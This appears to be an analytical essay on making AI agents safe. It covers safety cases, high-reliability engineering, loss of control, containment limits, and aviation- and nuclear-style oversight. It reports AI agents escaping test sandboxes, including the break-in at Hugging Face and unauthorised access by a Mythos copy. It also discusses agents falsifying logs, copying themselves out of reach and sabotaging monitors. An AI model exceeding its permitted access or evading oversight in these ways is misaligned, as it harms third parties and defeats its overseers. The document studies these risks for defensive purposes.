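Some researchers would rest more of the case on the model itself. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on a training method in which AI systems argue with each other and get rewards for winning. Its argument has four parts: the agent has become good at debating, a good debater is mostly honest, the agent will stay about as honest after release, and the setting can tolerate some errors. The sketch lists open research problems that would have to be solved before the argument became compelling. The fourth part would also be a problem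 in the office, where a mistake in meeting notes is tolerable but a single leak of the customer records would use up the company's allowance for the year.

### Byrnes on high-reliability engineering

Steven Byrnes, the critic of LeCun's planner, worked as a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021. His colleagues there built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and electronics for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, describes what such work demands. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do what the most capable people do.)

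The engineers know exactly what the device should do in every situation that matters, and which temperatures, vibrations and attacks it has to withstand. They understand it well enough to predict its performance from the tolerances of its parts. Their tests produce large amounts of data rather than a pass or fail, so a mismatch with the predictions can reveal something they left out. They also rely on careful assembly, inspection and the study of near misses.

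Byrnes was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had urged AI safety researchers to adopt best practice from other fields and write a detailed specification, perhaps hundreds of pages long. Byrnes thinks nobody can write one for AGI. He imagines an AI that founds and runs an innovative company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how Bezos should run a cloud computing business, because the modern version of that business didn't exist until he and his staff invented it. An AI founder would be valuable because it could invent things nobody had thought of, which is also why nobody could specify its work in advance.

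The office agent presents the same difficulty on a much smaller scale. Someone who tells it to sort out the problem with the Lisbon order usually hasn't worked out what the right action is, which is much of the reason they need help.

One reader of the essay, citing Leveson's methods, suggested that the specification could simply list what the AI must not do. Byrnes replies to a similar objection in the essay. He argues that if the AI obeys only the letter of the prohibitions, a clever AI will find loopholes however long the list is. If it obeys their spirit, the single entry "Don't do bad things" would do as well as 300 pages, and nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably obeys either. His reply works against prohibitions that the AI has to interpret, but less well against those enforced by other software, such as a missing permission to delete. However, enforced prohibitions cover only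 the harms that such software can recognise.

Byrnes still accepts much of Achiam's argument. He regards the engineers' practices as the bare minimum for any system that has to work the first time in a new situation, and he thinks AGI will eventually be such a system. The Parker team couldn't test its device at the Sun, but it worked there, which shows that deep understanding can substitute for a full-scale trial. He expects that a specification for AGI would have to describe the system's motives instead of its actions. He doesn't know how to write such a specification, and he thinks no AI company has the ability, culture or time to do this kind of work.

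Another reader pointed out that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots, and that these get longer as the models improve. This is fair evidence that specifications help with today's models. It is weaker evidence about whether they would still work in situations unlike any the developers tested, which is Byrnes's concern.

### Loss of control as a series of failures

A safety case for the office treats an incident as something that happens within one task. Oliver Sourbut, who modelled loss-of-control risks for the British institute in 2024, uses Leveson's theory of accidents to describe a slower process. He thinks people usually lose control of AI through a series of failures, each making the next more likely, rather than in one decisive moment.

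In this picture, an agent sits at the bottom of a hierarchy. Its user and operator supervise it, company leaders supervise them, and regulators, courts and the public supervise the company. Every supervisor must be able to observe, understand what the observations mean, decide, and act. Losing any of these abilities is a hazard. An operator observes an agent mostly through its logs, so false log entries prevent the operator from seeing what the agent did. A regulator may have good information but too few staff to make sense of it. A government may understand the danger but be unable to act because the agent has copied itself to computers beyond the government's reach.

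Unlike a factory machine, AI can affect every level of supervision above it, according to Sourbut, because it can influence voters, persuade managers, sabotage research or get into the systems that monitor it. Even harmless automation can weaken supervision, because if AI does the work of most of a laboratory's staff, fewer people remain who might notice a problem and report it.

For the office, this suggests measuring how well supervision works as well as how the agent behaves. The company could track what share of the agent's actions it records in logs the agent can't write to, how long staff take to stop an agent in a drill, and how often managers reject a request. If managers reject none of 5,000 requests, they may have stopped reading them. These measures give early warning, but not a probability the company could compare with its target. Sourbut also thinks AI could strengthen supervision,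 for example by helping investigators trace which agent did what.

### What the undecidability proof rules out

Some people think that no amount of engineering could contain a sufficiently advanced AI. They can cite a 2021 proof by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues that perfect containment of a superintelligence is *undecidable* in general, meaning that no program can correctly decide in every case whether an AI will do harm.

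The proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can take any other program and its input and always tell correctly whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose someone had a perfect harm checker, called Harm(*P*, *x*), which says whether running program *P* on input *x* will hurt people. Take any harmless calculation *T* with input *y*, and write a new program:

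1. Run *T* on *y*.
2. When *T* stops, do something harmful.

The new program does harm if and only if *T* stops, so the harm checker would reveal whether *T* stops. Turing proved that no program can do this for every *T*, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

The theorem is sound, but it applies only to a single checker that has to be right about every possible program. Engineers need to be right only about the system they are working on. If a sandbox stops every program after an hour, it doesn't matter whether the program would have run for ever. A checker can also reject every program it can't prove safe. It will then reject some harmless programs, but it need never accept a harmful one, as long as its definition of harm is correct.

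Canada's national AI safety institute has published a containment playbook for keeping AI agents from doing harm beyond their intended tasks (University of Toronto, *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment*). Organisations can adapt it to the level of risk they face.

The theorem does suggest that a more general agent will have more of its work rejected. A cautious checker rejects whatever it can't verify, and it can verify less of an agent's work as that work becomes more varied. For the office agent, it might have to reject most of the code and nearly all of the email.

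### Narrowing the use

The better answer for defenders of the engineering approach is for the company to reduce what the agent does until someone can make a safety case for it, as the hospital did with its pump, rather than to try harder with the general agent. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) holds that the method applies to general-purpose AI as well as narrow AI, provided that the argument is sensitive to context and proportionate to the risk.

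Suppose the company first uses the agent to read invoices from known suppliers and fill in a form with the supplier, order number and amount. The agent has no web access, can't run code and can't send messages. Ordinary software takes the bank account from the company's own supplier list, checks the amount against the order, blocks second payments for the same order and passes any invoice above $500 to a person for review.

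Every step of the safety case is now easier. The boundary is the form, because nothing else the agent writes has any effect. The domain is invoices from listed suppliers, and software can check the sender. The hazards are payments that are wrong, late, missing or made twice. With 200 invoices a day, the company can lose at most $100,000 a day, even if every payment is wrong. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the expected loss is at most $100 a day. A finance director can decide whether those losses are acceptable without knowing anything about the model's motives, and the $100,000 limit doesn't depend on how the model behaves in tests.

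Once this works, the company can add another task with its own limits and its own case. In a related argument, one reader told Byrnes that engineers should aim for very high reliability on narrow tasks and accept that this won't solve everything. Byrnes answered that this is like making a car safe on a dry indoor track at 10 kilometres an hour, which is better than nothing but is little evidence of how safe the car would be in cold rain at high speed. The comparison is good, but one reply is that a company can keep the car on the track, since many useful machines, such as lifts and airport trains, run only on fixed routes.

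Keeping to narrow agents has two difficulties. First, a safety case for each agent doesn't show that the agents are safe together. If the company ends up with 30 narrow agents, they form 435 pairs (30 × 29 ÷ 2) that might interact, and all 30 may run on the same model and fail on the same day. Second, there is commercial pressure. Byrnes expects enormous profits to draw companies towards AI that can run whole businesses on its own, and the office staff will feel a milder temptation to use a more general agent when the invoice agent can't answer a supplier's question.

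Narrowing the use also doesn't help the developer, who has to train and test the general model before anyone can build an invoice agent from it. The Hugging Face break-in and the attack on the software maintainer both happened during tests. A laboratory that wants to know whether a model can attack computers has to let it try, but can still limit what the model can reach. Anthropic notes that the British institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests.

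## Proposals to run AI like aviation or nuclear power

AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to cut their test agents off from the internet. In July 2026, three days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that no law governed the security of models that developers run internally. Jet engine makers have much less freedom, because a regulator decides whether their engines may power passenger planes and outside investigators study their failures. Some people now want similar oversight of AI companies.

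### What aviation has besides engineers

Engineers were able to trace the death on Southwest flight 1380 to a weak cowl only because the NTSB had a legal right to the wreckage and records. Airlines then inspected their other engines because the FAA ordered them to. The table compares four such institutions with their nearest equivalents for AI in the United States.

| Institution | Aviation | AI in December 2026 |
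|---|---|---|
| Independent certification | The FAA approves each design before it carries passengers | Developers test their own models and invite outside testers if they wish |
| Compulsory incident reporting | Operators must report listed events at once, even without injuries | State laws with very high thresholds |
| No-blame investigation | The NTSB, which can compel companies to hand over evidence | Researchers whom the company lets in, as OpenAI did with METR |
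| Power to ground a fleet | The FAA can ground every aircraft of a type | Companies delay or withdraw their own models |

Under international rules, the only purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, and US law keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages. A mechanic or manager who made a mistake therefore has less reason to hide it.

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, and the aircraft stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a comparable power to require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. A model that runs only on its developer's servers would be easier to ground than an aircraft, because the developer could switch it off in minutes, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

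The 737 MAX also shows how these institutions can fail. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, and many other countries grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He helped draft its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. He resigned and explained why in an essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

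Robinson argues that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the guardrails. In passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he writes that this method guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures are getting bigger as the systems become more capable. The method, which Robinson had watched OpenAI practise, is close to LeCun's continuous refinement.

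He wants the leading AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", so that an ordinary human error can't lead to disaster. He also wants them to put more weight on safety expertise and research before they build more capable systems. He writes that at OpenAI he never met a colleague with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down. He thinks new rules and laws won't be enough unless the companies' culture changes too, but he also thinks much of the pressure to change has to come from outside.

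Josh Marshall watched Robinson's later interview with the journalist Ezra Klein and took Robinson's basic argument to be that government regulation is necessary. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, Marshall finds this reasonable whether advanced AI is inherently dangerous or its developers are just sloppy.

At OpenAI in June 2026, such a system might have required someone outside the test team to approve the sandbox's network connections. It might also have stopped the on-call staff from deciding on their own to continue the test after an alert. Either rule could have prevented the break-in without any new science.

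Robinson says AI companies "don't know how – but other people do", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. He is convincing on how to run a hazardous site. Khlaaf, who used to audit systems in nuclear plants, told Booth that those plants often air-gap their systems and have a very different idea of safety than big technology companies do. But a reactor engineer can't find out what a model will do when it isn't being watched any better than anyone else can. Robinson himself calls the industry's measures of how well AI matches human values "coarse".

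Robinson's complaint predates the incidents. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* quotes Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, as writing in 2021 that rejecting other professions' safety practices wholesale was "one of the dumbest mistakes" clever people had ever made. If Robinson's account is right, having a senior supporter of those practices did not lead OpenAI to bring in people experienced in them. Robinson says he and his colleagues were too busy "sprinting" to consider big changes.

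OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it is expanding its work with outside evaluators. It had just shelved a model that failed its safety tests, which is good evidence that it can stop a launch. But OpenAI set those tests itself and decided what counted as failing.

### Bhardwaj and the nuclear industry's example

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, published in October 2026, Akhil Bhardwaj calls government regulation essential but thinks a more immediate question is whether AI companies can act together before they lose credibility and face legal consequences. He describes the largest AI firms as hostages of one another. If one pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel they have to follow. His model is the nuclear industry, which managed to regulate itself.

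In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, without serious damage, but the lesson had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania. Later that year, the American companies that owned reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams that include staff from other companies' plants to inspect each site, passes on lessons from incidents and grades the plants. The industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

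To copy this, AI companies would have to let their rivals' engineers examine their sandboxes, tell each other about escapes, and accept grades that cost them money.

AI companies might all gain from an agreement to spend more on safety. Suppose six companies each have a 2 per cent chance a year of an accident so bad that the backlash costs every one of them $10 billion. Each can halve its own chance by spending $300 million a year. A company that does this alone saves 1 per cent of $10 billion, or $100 million a year, which is less than it spends. If all six do it, each company's expected loss falls from $1.2 billion to $600 million a year, a saving of twice what it spends. But a company would do better still if the other five paid and it didn't, so the agreement would have to be enforceable.

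The reactor owners had two advantages over AI companies. Most sold electricity in separate territories, so they could help another plant without losing customers to it, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers. They also had a regulator that could shut plants down. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The plant's managers lost their jobs only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. Bhardwaj's proposal would probably work better as a supplement to a regulator than as a substitute for one.

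### When a company must report an incident

OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both laws on advanced AI, require large developers to report critical safety incidents. But according to Booth, the duty applies only to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

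The break-in did not put dozens of lives at risk, and the damage at Hugging Face was far below $1 billion. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank, told Booth that with thresholds this high, companies will report only the most serious incidents. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, says that the legislature's version would have covered the break-in, but that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

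Other incidents have also fallen well below the thresholds. Bot Mutiny reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found unapproved edits by agents it believes were OpenAI's. The same agents tried to exploit a note-taking tool, and their traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. OpenAI has also told the operators of six Australian government websites that its agents accessed the sites.

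Aviation's reporting rule is stricter because it depends on the kind of event. An American operator must notify the NTSB immediately if turbine parts escape from an engine other than through the exhaust, even if the aircraft lands safely and nobody is hurt. An equivalent rule for AI would require operators to report any agent that reaches a network they meant to block. OpenAI would then have had to report in late May, when one of its teams noticed the forbidden access, more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

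A lower reporting threshold would still miss incidents the company doesn't notice. Anthropic learned that one internal copy of its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access when the model emailed a researcher. Looking for past incidents is also expensive. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity. A reporting duty would therefore also have to require companies to monitor their agents and keep the logs.

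It would also help to decide what consequences a report can have. Bores called the break-in a crime, and he may be right, but a company that expects prosecution will tell investigators as little as it can. Aviation reduces this problem by investigating causes separately from deciding whom to punish.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments to rules. On 29 September 2026, AI executives met President Trump and signed a set of such commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November.) Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* says the executives presented the accord as self-regulation in place of government rules, with internal controls on AI systems and outside analysts. Bot Mutiny reports that TechCrunch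 called the pledge hastily written and non-binding.

The accord's deadlines were set in December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If the companies and the government meet these deadlines, the auditors will start work a month before they have a common standard to audit against.

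The accord covers part of what Robinson asked for, since an outside auditor might question a shared login or a test that nobody monitors. It is much less like aircraft certification, because an aircraft can't carry passengers until the FAA approves it, while an AI company can release a model even if its auditor objects. AI companies also choose and pay their auditors, as companies do for their financial accounts. This is a well-known weakness of financial auditing, but there the law requires companies to publish audited accounts and a separate body inspects the auditors, and AI auditing has neither safeguard yet.

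### Making companies pay

Another approach is to let companies choose their own precautions and hold them liable for the damage when those precautions fail. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that companies are responsible for what their agents do, and Kapoor and Narayanan take the same position. Liability has a clear advantage over certification because officials don't have to know in advance which precautions work. It also suits incidents like the break-in, where the victim can add up the cost of new machines, specialists and lost working time.

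Legal liability works less well for disasters. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the company can't pay out more than it is worth, so its own expected cost is only $100 million a year, and the threat of lawsuits gives it reason to spend only a tenth as much on precautions as the risk justifies.

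Nuclear power has a partial remedy in the Price–Anderson Act, which requires every American reactor to carry insurance. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute, up to a limit. This gives each owner a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. A similar pool for AI companies would strengthen Bhardwaj's proposal, though insurers have decades of experience with reactors and very little with AI agents.

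Victims also have to know whom to sue. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it didn't know who was responsible, and it learned this from OpenAI. A company that expects a large claim has a reason to keep quiet, so liability needs compulsory reporting to work. Liability and compulsory reporting can coexist with no-blame investigation, as they do in aviation, where passengers' families can sue an airline or a manufacturer but have to prove their case without the NTSB's report.

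### Would market pressure be enough?

If unsafe AI is hard to sell, companies might become careful without any of these institutions. Companies do face some commercial pressure of this kind. A New Lines Institute policy report (2026) argues that today's general-purpose models can't meet the standard for safety-critical work, and that this sharply limits their economic value. A developer whose model met that standard would gain hospitals and power companies as customers.

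In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) rejects the argument that safety will take care of itself. He sees some truth in it, because an agent that acts on its own has to be safe to be useful, but he thinks markets and institutions adapt more slowly than AI develops.

His example is aviation, where everyone has a strong interest in safety. Commercial flying now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. But deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold, which means that they halved roughly every seven and a half years. Barak thinks AI might make a leap comparable to going from bicycles to spaceships in a decade. At aviation's pace, ten years would reduce the death rate by a factor of only

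10^(2 × 10/50) = 10^0.4 ≈ 2.5

To become a hundred times safer in a decade, AI would have to halve its rate of harm every 18 months.

Aviation had regulators throughout those 50 years, so market pressure alone would probably have taken longer. The example therefore supports Barak's conclusion more strongly than he claims.

He adds that aviation can measure a simple outcome, whether the aircraft landed safely, while general-purpose AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can. Airline customers can compare accident records, but a company choosing between two AI agents has no similar number, and it isn't obvious how to weigh a leaked file against a false tip to the police.

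Market pressure can also be weak when a company's failure harms outsiders. The break-in harmed Hugging Face, while OpenAI's customers lost no data and had little reason to leave.

### Certifying something that keeps changing

Certification may be too slow for AI. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, with another version in between. A regulator that needed a year to certify a model would approve Fable 5 in June 2027, when few customers would still want it. A shorter review would give the regulator less time to find the rare failures that matter most.

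A regulator could instead license a company's test facility, which changes more slowly than the models tested there. The licence would cover the facility's network connections, its alarms and the people who can stop a test, and the company could then test successive models without applying again. Similarly, a nuclear plant doesn't need a new licence each time it loads fresh fuel, because its licence covers the plant and the way its staff run it. Robinson's comparison with nuclear plants works better here than the one with jet engines, because an AI laboratory is more like a site where hazardous work goes on than like a finished product.

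A sandbox that held one model may not hold the next, however, because a model, unlike reactor fuel, can look for a way out. The licence would have to require new test attacks on the facility whenever the models became more capable. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company always tries to patch its sandboxes after an escape, but nobody can patch against everything a creative AI might do. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a nonprofit, wants stronger containment but warns that even the best practices may not be good enough. If he is right, the licence would also need to limit which models the company may test there.

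LeCun objects that early rules may lock in the wrong design. Nobody in 1920 could have written useful rules for jet engines, and he thinks the same is true of rules for superhuman AI today. He is right about detailed technical standards. Rules from 1920 would have dealt with propellers and pistons, and the test that fires birds into a jet engine's fan would have made no sense. California's SB 53 may already have this problem. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but a better training method could produce an equally dangerous model with fewer.

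Aviation's regulatory institutions predate the jet engine. The US Air Commerce Act of 1926 had the government license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents, eleven years before the first turbojet ran. Officials could later write rules for jets because the government already had the power to regulate aircraft and examine wrecks. A duty to report escapes from a sandbox would also outlast changes in technology, since it would apply whether the agent inside was a language model or one of LeCun's planners.
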